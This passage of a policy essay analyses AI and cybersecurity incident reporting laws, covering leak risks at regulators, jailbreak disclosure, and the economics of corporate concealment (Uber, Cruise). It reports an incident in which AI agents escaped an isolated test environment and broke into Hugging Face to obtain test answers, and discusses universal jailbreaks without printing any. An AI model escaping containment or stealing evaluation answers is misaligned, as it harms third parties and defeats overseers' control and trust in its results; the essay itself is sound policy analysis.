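If *q* is 1%, an invented but not absurd figure, the chance of a leak is about 3% with three offices. A notice about a product sold throughout the EU can reach 27 national teams and ENISA, and with 28 offices the chance is about 25%. The real risk could be lower, because a delayed notice reaches fewer teams, or higher, because they all use the same platform and a thief might need to break in only once. AI incidents go to fewer offices. From January 2027, an incident that qualifies in California, New York, Illinois and the EU could go to five offices at first, and the chance of a leak would be about 5% on the same assumption.

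The system has run for less than three months. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the platform was live by mid-September. Only three in ten companies were prepared, according to the title of Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a press release that the German digital industry association issued the day before the duty began. On 1 December, heise online (2026) summarised the German government's first assessment, which found that the reporting procedures work but that there are gaps in capacity and at the bodies that test products. These findings don't address the open letter's concern, which was the security of the stored reports rather than companies' ability to file them. A short period without a known theft is weak evidence that the reports are secure, since such thefts often take months to come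 to light.

### Misuse by the authority

China is the most worrying example of how a state can use a reporting duty. Under regulations in force since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China must report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. Unlike the European duty, this one applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw, so the ministry can learn of vulnerabilities that no attacker has found. The regulations also restrict publishing vulnerabilities before a patch is ready, and forbid sharing undisclosed ones with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier.

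The state takes the order of notification seriously. In late 2021, researchers at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used logging tool, and reported it to the tool's American maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found from Chinese public documents that the ministry shares reports with the national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, as well as a university and a security company with past ties to military hacking. Microsoft had already noted in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that China-based groups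 were using more zero-days (vulnerabilities with no patch), and judged that this "likely" reflected the first full year of the reporting rule.

This evidence establishes that mandatory reports can reach attackers, but not how often they lead to attacks. Neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council traced a particular vulnerability from a company's mandatory report to an attack. Counts of zero-days include only the ones that defenders catch, so better detection can look like more hacking. Chinese groups may also have been finding or buying more flaws themselves. The most direct case predates the 2021 rule. According to MIT Technology Review, American officials concluded that an iPhone exploit shown at a Chinese hacking contest in 2018 was soon used to spy on Uyghurs. That exploit did not come from a mandatory report, but the case makes the suspicion about the rule hard to dismiss.

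None of the state offices that receive reports under the American AI laws gathers foreign intelligence. But California's officials may forward a report to the federal government, and the state's statute does not limit what a federal agency may then do with it. A report that described how to defeat a foreign developer's safeguards would be useful to an intelligence service.

### Break-ins at the regulator

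Even if the authority collecting reports is honest, hackers can steal them. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system companies use to send filings to the SEC. They got in through a component that lets companies submit test filings to check that a document will go through. Some of these tests contained real, unannounced earnings figures. The SEC later alleged that a Ukrainian hacker had passed the stolen files to traders, who traded shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

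The SEC found and patched the weakness in 2016, but its chair did not disclose the intrusion until September 2017, after the agency had learned that the thieves might have traded on the material. The files did not describe security flaws, but thieves have the same motive to steal incident reports, because breaking into one regulator can give them valuable secrets from many companies.

The second case is closer to incident reporting. In January 2024, an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical plants had used it to submit assessments of their vulnerabilities to the government, along with their plans for protecting dangerous substances from theft and sabotage. The intruder got in through a remote-access product made by Ivanti, installed software that allowed later access, and used that software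 several times over two days. Days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in that product.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. It said the files were encrypted and the intruder could not reach the keys, but it still warned the plants that someone might have seen their submissions. The agency was keeping sensitive documents from the chemical programme even though its legal authority to enforce the programme had lapsed in July 2023. An authority can reduce the risk of a leak by deleting documents it no longer uses.

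A third episode illustrates the damage a stolen vulnerability can do. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it, which shows that a vulnerability can stay dangerous well after the fix comes out. The NSA had not learned of the flaw through a reporting law, so the episode is not evidence of how often such laws cause leaks.

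The storage provision in California's SB 53 is oddly narrow. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to "reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know, and to protect those reports from unauthorised access. It appears in a subdivision about developers' regular summaries of the risks of using their own models, though it arguably also covers an incident report in which the developer has ticked the box for internal use. The statute gives no equivalent protection to reports of incidents involving models already on the market, although these could be just as useful to an attacker. General state rules on information security presumably still apply.

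### Copies and publications

The purpose of collecting a report is often to share it with people who can act on it, so each recipient has to be trustworthy. Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of Windows flaws so they can prepare protections before the patch comes out. In 2012, attack code for one such flaw appeared on a Chinese website almost as soon as the patch was released. Microsoft concluded that a partner in the programme, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech, had breached its confidentiality agreement, and expelled it. This happened in a voluntary programme whose members had signed contracts, and a legislature's staff usually sign no such contract before reading an agency's report.

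Where a law requires a public report, publishing it too soon can do harm even if every official is discreet. The SEC's rule on material cyber incidents, whose four-day deadline featured in the complaint against MeridianLink, has an exception for such cases. A company may delay its filing if the US Attorney General determines that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for risks to national security. Any further delay requires an order from the SEC. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, the danger must come from the publication itself, so a serious incident is not enough to justify a delay. A delay may be justified, for example, if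 the attack used a technique that has no well-known mitigation yet.

At least two companies have disclosed in filings that they were allowed to delay an announcement. The telecommunications company AT&T got two delays, in May and June 2024, before it announced in July that thieves had taken call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. In September 2025, the Justice Department approved a delay for F5, which makes equipment that directs and protects network traffic. F5 announced in October that state-backed hackers had copied some of its source code and information about vulnerabilities it was still working on. It released patches the same day. If F5 had announced the theft in September, other attackers would have learned that its products had unfixed flaws worth looking for.

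The exception may be rare because companies seldom need it. They do not have to include technical detail that would hamper their response, so most can announce an incident without revealing much. But the exception is also slow to obtain, and a company has only days to bring in the FBI and persuade the Justice Department, while its engineers are still working out what happened.

Reports under the state AI laws stay out of public records, but California's anonymised yearly summary could still reveal which developer had an incident. The California Legislature told the Office of Emergency Services to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or public safety, but anonymity is hard to provide when there are only a handful of frontier developers. If the summary lists three incidents of one kind and a developer knows that two were its own, it learns that a competitor had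 the third and can probably guess which one.

An attacker could also submit false reports to learn about real ones. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, describes this risk for any scheme that publishes only totals. Suppose an authority hides every category with fewer than three incidents. If an attacker gets two false incidents into a category and a total of three appears, the attacker can work out that the category holds one real incident. This is possible in principle in California, where members of the public may submit reports, but the false reports would have to fool the Office's reviewers because the summary covers only incidents they have reviewed.

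The standard mathematical defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a published figure so that it barely depends on any single report. At a common setting, the noise in a simple count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is negligible in a total of 1,000, but it makes a total of two nearly meaningless. California's first summaries will probably contain very small numbers, so officials may have to choose between a vague description and an exact figure that identifies someone.

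### How flaws in AI safeguards differ

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. Jailbreaks differ from ordinary software vulnerabilities in ways that make a leaked report more harmful.

A leaked report can save an attacker more work when it describes a jailbreak than when it describes a software flaw. An attacker who reads that a product has a flaw in its login system must still find the flaw and write code to exploit it. A jailbreak may consist of ordinary text, so a single complete example, the most natural proof to attach to a report, can be all a reader needs to use it. Censoring the model's dangerous answer does not help much if the report still includes the question that produced it.

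The fix may also take longer, although experts disagree. Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting vulnerabilities because, it says, they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues instead that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions can be right for different flaws. Blocking one jailbreak is easier than making a model robust, and research by one of the paper's two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. If the underlying weakness remains after the fix, a leaked report is still a useful starting point for the next attempt. A developer that has released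 a model's weights for anyone to download also cannot repair the copies that other people hold.

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so one company's report can expose its competitors before they know they are vulnerable. Confidentiality makes this problem worse. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that get their models to help with weapons of mass destruction, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants must sign confidentiality agreements so broad that it is unclear whether they may warn a second developer. Anthropic runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that get one of its models to help with cyberattacks. Researchers in that programme need not sign such an agreement and may tell other affected companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also arranged for its members to share such information.

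SB 53 does not include other developers among the bodies to which officials may send an incident report. If one company reported a jailbreak that also worked on three other companies' models, the law would neither require nor explicitly allow the Office of Emergency Services to warn them.

Few jailbreaks will reach California officials through the mandatory channel, because a successful jailbreak has to be reported only if it leads to a critical safety incident. Researchers who find jailbreaks mostly have to approach the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave relate that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI, including redacted proof that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. A researcher in that position has disclosed something dangerous without knowing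 who can read it or whether anybody will fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for repairs. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done this for ordinary software since 1988.

### How much a report should contain

These cases are a reason to keep reports short, as SB 53 largely does by requiring a "short and plain statement" of the incident. Someone who stole a file of such reports would learn which companies had incidents but probably not how to repeat one.

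Investigators would not learn much either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) illustrates this with an incident from July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI voluntarily published a summary. Arnold and Llerena list what remained unknown, including how hard the environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen warning signs before.

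Pustozerova and colleagues want a far more detailed record of security incidents involving agents. It would cover the agent's full working context, its memory, every tool it used, the messages between agents, and the identity and permissions under which it took each step. They have good reason to want this, because an agent's failure can arise from a long sequence of harmless-looking steps, and a manipulated instruction may disappear once the task ends. But a record this complete would contain the attack itself, and possibly customer data and working credentials.

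The table compares what the law requires with what these papers propose. The last column gives a judgement of how dangerous a leak would be before the weakness is fixed.

| Information | SB 53 | What investigators want | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Date of the incident | Times of detection and containment | Low |
| Course of events | Short statement | Full record of inputs, actions and tool use | High, if it contains a working method |
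| State of the safeguards | Not required | Design of the test environment, safeguards switched off | High |
| Detection | Not required | Whether monitoring caught it, and after how long | Medium, since it shows what monitoring misses |
| Earlier warning signs | Not required | Similar incidents before this one | Low |
| Warnings to victims | Not required | How soon the developer told those affected | Low |

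Secrecy therefore justifies only some of the gaps in California's form. The Legislature could have asked how long a developer took to notice an incident and whether it had ignored earlier ones. The answers would help officials judge whether the developer is competent, and they would be almost useless to an attacker.

The rows marked high involve a real trade-off, which Europe and California have settled differently. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks its signatories for a root cause analysis that covers the inputs to the model and any circumvented safeguards. After an incident involving a jailbreak, that analysis could include the jailbreak itself. The EU's AI Office could then check whether other models have the same weakness, which California's disaster agency could not do from a short statement. But the AI Office would also hold a collection of methods that have already caused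 serious harm.

Pustozerova and colleagues would let a company keep the detailed log, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, and give the authority only a selection from it. They suggest replacing free text with fixed categories broad enough that each contains many incidents. This protects secrets better than California's plain statement does, because a careless writer can disclose them in free text. But fixed categories describe unanticipated events poorly, and in AI those are often the events officials most need to hear about.

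Longer reports also encourage attacks aimed at the reports themselves. The same authors describe an attacker who strikes a company solely to force it to disclose confidential information in the required report. This works only if the attacker can see the report, so it is far more plausible where reports are public than under the state AI laws. They also warn that if a company or an authority uses AI agents to write or analyse reports, flaws in those agents could expose what the agents have read. They cite no documented case of either threat.

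### The cryptography statement of December 2026

A recent disclosure shows one way to warn people about a weakness without helping attackers exploit it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies faced the same problem as someone reporting a jailbreak that has no quick fix, although this was not an incident report, since no model had caused harm and the statement described no law requiring disclosure. The remedy is for organisations everywhere to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Even the two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

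The companies disclosed the weaknesses in stages. They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to reveal and when. On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to the newer standards. Three days later, the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not name any algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

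Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes in detail an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could study them without criminals gaining anything to exploit. In the December case, by contrast, more people depended on what was broken.

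Staged disclosure still helps attackers somewhat. They now know that weaknesses exist, that AI models can find them, and that the search should concentrate on the older algorithms. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too. Anthropic and OpenAI accept this, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On that view, withholding the methods gives people time to move to new standards but does not keep the methods secret permanently. The arrangement also depends on trusting the US government with an unfixed weakness in other countries' communications, the same kind of trust that critics of the Chinese rule refuse to place in China's government.

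Outsiders, meanwhile, had very little information to act on. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and the government issued statements to calm them. A bank that read the NSA's advice on 2 December could not tell which of its systems were at risk, or whether it had days or months to replace them.

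## When penalties and lawsuits make silence cheaper

A company can defeat a reporting duty by finding an incident and telling nobody. When only a developer's own staff know that a reportable incident happened, reporting it will harm the developer almost immediately, while concealing it will harm the developer only if the truth comes out.

### When reporting is the cheaper choice

Let *R* be everything a report would cost the company, including lawyers, lawsuits and lost customers. Let *q* be the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, *H* the cost of exposure after hiding it, and *F* the fine for failing to report. A company that cares only about money will report if

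*R* ≤ *q*(*H* + *F*).

*H* is usually larger than *R*, because a company caught hiding an incident has to answer for the cover-up as well. But the company pays *H* only if someone discovers the incident.

Suppose *R* is $40 million, *H* is $60 million and *q* is 0.2. These values are illustrative, but $40 million is plausible for *R*. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites an estimate that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $1.9 billion, that is about $40 million. Without a fine, silence costs this company an average of $12 million. The fine would have to reach $140 million for reporting to cost no more than silence.

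| Situation | *R* | *q* | *H* | *F* | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $40m | 0.2 | $60m | $1m | $12.2m | Hide |
| New York's or Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation | $40m | 0.2 | $60m | $3m | $12.6m | Hide |
| Break-even fine | $40m | 0.2 | $60m | $140m | $40m | Equal |
| EU maximum, revenue of $10 billion | $40m | 0.2 | $60m | $300m | $72m | Report |
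| California's maximum, exposure likely | $40m | 0.7 | $60m | $1m | $42.7m | Report |
| Legal protection for reports, no fine | $10m | 0.2 | $60m | none | $12m | Report |

California's SB 53 adds only $0.2 million to the average cost of hiding an incident, so a company that would have stayed silent without the penalty will almost certainly stay silent with it. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is high enough to change the decision for any developer with revenue above about $4.7 billion. But companies give less weight to a maximum they don't expect to pay. If the developer with $10 billion in revenue expects a fine of only $30 million, hiding costs it $18 million on average, which is again less than the cost of reporting. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a start-up with $50 million in assets could lose at most $50 million by hiding, or $10 million on average,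 however large the penalty.

Better detection achieves what a small fine cannot. Under California's maximum, reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of exposure passes about 66%.

Lowering *R* can work as well, and California's confidentiality clause may already do this. A report that stays in the disaster agency's files doesn't drive customers away. The company pays a direct cost, *c*, for preparing the report and dealing with officials, and the incident may still become public by some other route. If *E* is the loss from exposure after an honest report, then *R* = *c* + *qE*, and the condition for reporting becomes

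*c* ≤ *q*(*H* − *E* + *F*).

The difference *H* − *E* is the extra loss a company suffers for having hidden the incident. With *E* at $40 million and *c* at $2 million, *R* is $10 million, as in the last row of the table. Without any fine, this company would report as long as the direct cost stayed below $4 million. But a company lawyer who expects the report to surface in court will put *R* much closer to $40 million. The effect of the California law may therefore depend much more on whether companies trust its confidentiality than on its penalty.

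### A discount for coming forward

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the standard economic rule for setting fines when the authorities catch only some offenders, which is to divide the harm by the chance of detection. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch a quarter of offenders, the fine should be $4,000, so that offenders pay $1,000 on average.

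Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option of confessing. With the same numbers, the authority would charge an offender who confesses slightly less than $1,000. Confessing is then the better choice, but the offence still costs almost as much as before, so the discount barely weakens deterrence. They identify two advantages. The authority saves the money it would have spent on catching people who now report themselves, and those people face a certain, moderate penalty instead of risking a severe one.

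The discount works well when most of the cost of confessing is a penalty owed to the state. For an AI developer, much of *R* may consist of claims by injured people and business lost to competitors, which forgiving a fine would not reduce. California also has little to forgive, because it imposes no penalty merely for having an incident, although a large developer can owe up to $1 million if the incident reveals that it broke its own published safety framework. If the whole $40 million in the example were private losses, a complete amnesty from the state would not reduce *R*.

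Jennifer Arlen, a New York University law professor who has long studied what makes companies report themselves, argues in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime* that they need a large, predictable benefit for doing so. A prosecutor's general promise to take cooperation into account does not guarantee that the benefit will be large or predictable.

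### How many companies an authority must check

Laube and Böhme model the decision for computer security breaches. A regulator audits companies at random and punishes any that failed to report a breach. They find that a company will report only if the chance of an audit is at least

disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + sanction).

This is the earlier condition with *H* equal to *R*, because in the model a company caught hiding a breach pays the same disclosure cost as a company that reported it, plus the sanction. If disclosure costs $40 million and the sanction is $1 million, the regulator would have to audit about 98% of companies. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the regulator would have to audit half. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so auditing half would mean about 40,000 audits in each period.

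There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so an authority could audit all of them. The main obstacle is getting the necessary expertise and access. No state requires such a check yet, even though Illinois plans audits.

A regulator could run fewer audits if it raised the sanction, but Laube and Böhme warn that this could also punish honest companies. In their model, auditors cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, and detection software is assumed to miss a fifth of breaches. With a fine of $140 million and the other numbers used above, a company that honestly missed an incident would face the same average loss of $40 million as one that concealed it. The American AI laws avoid this unfairness by basing the reporting deadline on what the company knew, but officials then have to prove what it knew.

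Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting to authorities benefits society only if one company's breach is likely to harm others, disclosure is cheap, companies are good at detecting breaches, and the authority can turn reports into useful advice. In 2015 they considered the last condition unproven, and it remains unproven for AI incidents.

### Liability that discourages detection

A company can report only the problems it has found, and heavy liability can make finding them expensive. Arlen made this argument about crimes by employees in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) illustrate it with a company that is liable for every offence its employees commit. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so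 the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two because prosecutors can obtain the company's own records. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring.

Raising the fine does not help, since the company still expects to pay 50% more in fines if it monitors than if it doesn't. But the result depends on the numbers. In another example, monitoring reduces the offences to two and raises the probability of detection to only one in three. The company then expects to pay two-thirds of a fine, and monitoring is worthwhile if it is cheap enough.

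Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make the penalty depend on the company's conduct. Suppose a company that fails to monitor expects to pay twice what monitoring would have cost, and a company that monitors properly pays no fine. Every company then saves money by monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a version in which a company that monitors, investigates and reports gets a large reduction but still pays something for the harm, because otherwise it would have too little reason to limit risky business. Their remedy requires courts to know what adequate monitoring looks like. They expect this to be especially difficult in an industry that has no standard technology for monitoring, and frontier AI is such an industry.

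Hamdani and Klement reach a related conclusion about professional firms, such as accounting firms: penalties severe enough to destroy a firm may discourage its members from monitoring one another. In a companion model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) find that a reporting duty may have the opposite effect, leading companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. The results differ largely because of how each model treats ignorance. In Arlen's model, a company benefits from not knowing about an offence because one it hasn't detected is less likely to reach a prosecutor. In the models with audits, ignorance is no defence, so a company has reason to look for breaches before the auditor does.

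### Uber's hidden breach

Uber's handling of a 2016 data breach is unusually well documented because a criminal trial followed. The facts come from *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion on the conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer at the time of the breach.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach. Sullivan joined the company in 2015, gave the FTC a presentation on its data security and testified about its use of encryption. In October 2016, hackers got in by much the same route as in 2014. They downloaded unencrypted data, including the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that they took the personal details of 57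 million customers.

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the theft. Sullivan and colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers who find security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan then approved further statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted.

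Uber kept the breach secret for just over a year. In 2017 it hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and Sullivan told him falsely that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and announced the breach. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement it had negotiated with Uber and drew up a new one that added reporting duties. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle claims by the attorneys general of every state and the District of Columbia.

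Even with a loss of that size, concealment could have looked cheaper than disclosure. If Uber's staff had put the chance of exposure at 20%, a $148 million settlement would have had an expected cost of about $30 million, and they might have expected an honest report to cost more. Uber's earlier claims about encryption also made disclosure more damaging, and Sullivan's team knew that news of the breach would "play very badly based on previous assertions." AI developers that have publicly expressed confidence in their safeguards could face the same difficulty after an incident.

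A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, 2025). The appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025, holding that the agreement with the hackers could not authorise their intrusion after the fact, and refused a rehearing that November. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, and the docket lists the petition for the justices' conference of 25 June (*Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States*, 2026).

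The conviction is a weaker warning to AI developers than it might appear, because both charges required more than a missed reporting deadline. Obstruction required a federal investigation already under way, and misprision required a felony by the hackers. An executive who concealed the theft of model weights might commit misprision, but one who concealed a model's escape from its developer's control probably would not if no human criminal was involved.

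### Cruise's incomplete report

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, did report its incident but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. In 2023, companies had to report serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten. Cruise's initial reports described the collision but not the dragging.

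The maximum penalty for a related series of violations was more than $100 million. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. It also paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, and companies deciding whether to report will notice that figure more than the maximum.

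Other consequences were far more expensive than the fines. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing both safety and the company's misrepresentations. The chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The incomplete report was not the only cause, since the crash would have hurt Cruise anyway and the business was already losing a great deal of money. But the suspension probably deterred other robotaxi companies much more than the fines did. California's AI law has no equivalent penalty, because frontier developers don't need a state permit to operate.

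Cruise also probably did not weigh the costs at all. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its response, blamed poor leadership, misjudgement and an adversarial attitude towards officials. It did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Staff had planned to rely on a video to show regulators what happened in the crash, but connection problems interrupted it, and they did not describe the dragging aloud. A larger fine does little to prevent this kind of confusion, though it might persuade a company to prepare better.

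The case shows that a company has an option missing from the formula, which is to file a report on time but omit the most damaging fact. Filing on time protects the company from an accusation of silence, and SB 53's "short and plain statement" makes such an omission easy. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is again $1 million per violation.

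### How a report becomes evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. California's public records exemption covers only the state's copy of an incident report, and nothing in SB 53 prevents an injured person's lawyer from demanding the developer's copy.

The developer's copy could help a plaintiff in court. The rule against hearsay excludes many statements made outside the courtroom, but it generally does not exclude a company's own statements when offered against it. For most categories of critical safety incident, a developer explaining why the event qualifies must also acknowledge that someone died or suffered harm and that the model was involved. That acknowledgment could spare the plaintiff a long argument about what happened, though it does not concede negligence.

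If a company repairs a dangerous product after an accident, American evidence law bars a plaintiff from using the repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Many federal courts do not extend this protection to reports that analyse the accident. A developer can therefore face less legal risk from fixing a flaw than from writing down what the flaw was.

A detailed report can also expose a company's legal advice. Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged, so opponents cannot demand them. But most federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to the government loses the privilege against everyone else. A developer that tries to be helpful by adding its lawyers' analysis to a four-item form may be giving that analysis to future plaintiffs.

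Companies that suffer data breaches already act as if the risk of lawsuits is serious. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a report on its breach by the security firm Mandiant, rejecting the bank's claim that the report was protected. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 people who work on breach responses and found that lawyers often restrict who may see investigators' findings, and sometimes tell investigators to make no recommendations or write no final report. The interviews don't show how common each practice is, but they suggest that fear of lawsuits affects what a company records well before it decides what to tell an authority.

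In Europe, litigants have traditionally had much weaker powers to demand documents. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant presents a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Claimants can therefore obtain incident reports more easily, but defendants also take a greater risk if they withhold the underlying facts.

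Some argue that good reporting reduces the risk of litigation overall. A prompt report is evidence that the company took the incident seriously. Concealment can add claims of fraud, make a jury more willing to award punitive damages, and give plaintiffs extra time to sue. In the formula, all of these increase *H* − *E*, the extra loss from having hidden the incident.

Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti found in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* that the odds of a lawsuit after a data breach were about six times lower when the company had offered the people affected free credit monitoring. Companies that made the offer may have differed in other ways, so the offer may not have caused the whole difference. A confidential report to a disaster agency also gives an injured person nothing comparable to free credit monitoring. The study is therefore better evidence that treating victims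 well reduces lawsuits than that reporting to officials does.

### What breach notification laws have changed

Nobody can count the incidents that companies successfully hide, which makes it hard to test whether reporting laws reduce concealment. A 2013 thesis, *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, treats the number of notifications as the first effect to measure. But that number rises both when companies become more honest and when they suffer more breaches.

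The best-known study of these laws, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), estimated that they reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. It relied on differences in when American states adopted the laws. The result suggests that notices help people protect themselves or push companies to improve security, but it does not show how many companies still hid their breaches.

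In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack came to light, but by only 0.7% after a disclosed one. The researchers infer that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, and to disclose when investors already think there is roughly a 40% chance that an attack has happened.

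That pattern fits the formula, in which a company reports once exposure becomes likely enough. The hidden attacks were probably worse to begin with, so the gap in share prices doesn't measure how heavily investors punish concealment. The study could also include only hidden attacks that later came to light. If companies are best at hiding the most damaging attacks, the study understates the problem.

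California's original breach law suggests that companies are also more likely to report when doing so costs them less. Laube and Böhme note that the law produced many reports, and attribute this to companies having little to fear from compensation claims. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare California with a state where such claims were easier to win.

### What the formula leaves out

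The formula uses a fixed chance of exposure, but that chance depends on how many people know. If 100 employees know about an incident and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. That is close to the 66% at which reporting becomes cheaper than silence under California's maximum fine. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with regulators. In practice, employees don't decide independently, because they share managers, hold stock in the same company and watch what happens to the first person who speaks up.

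Protection for whistleblowers may therefore do more for reporting than the fine does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommended both whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events. SB 53 contains both. It prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees the law doesn't cover, such as a junior engineer with no responsibility for safety, have less protection.

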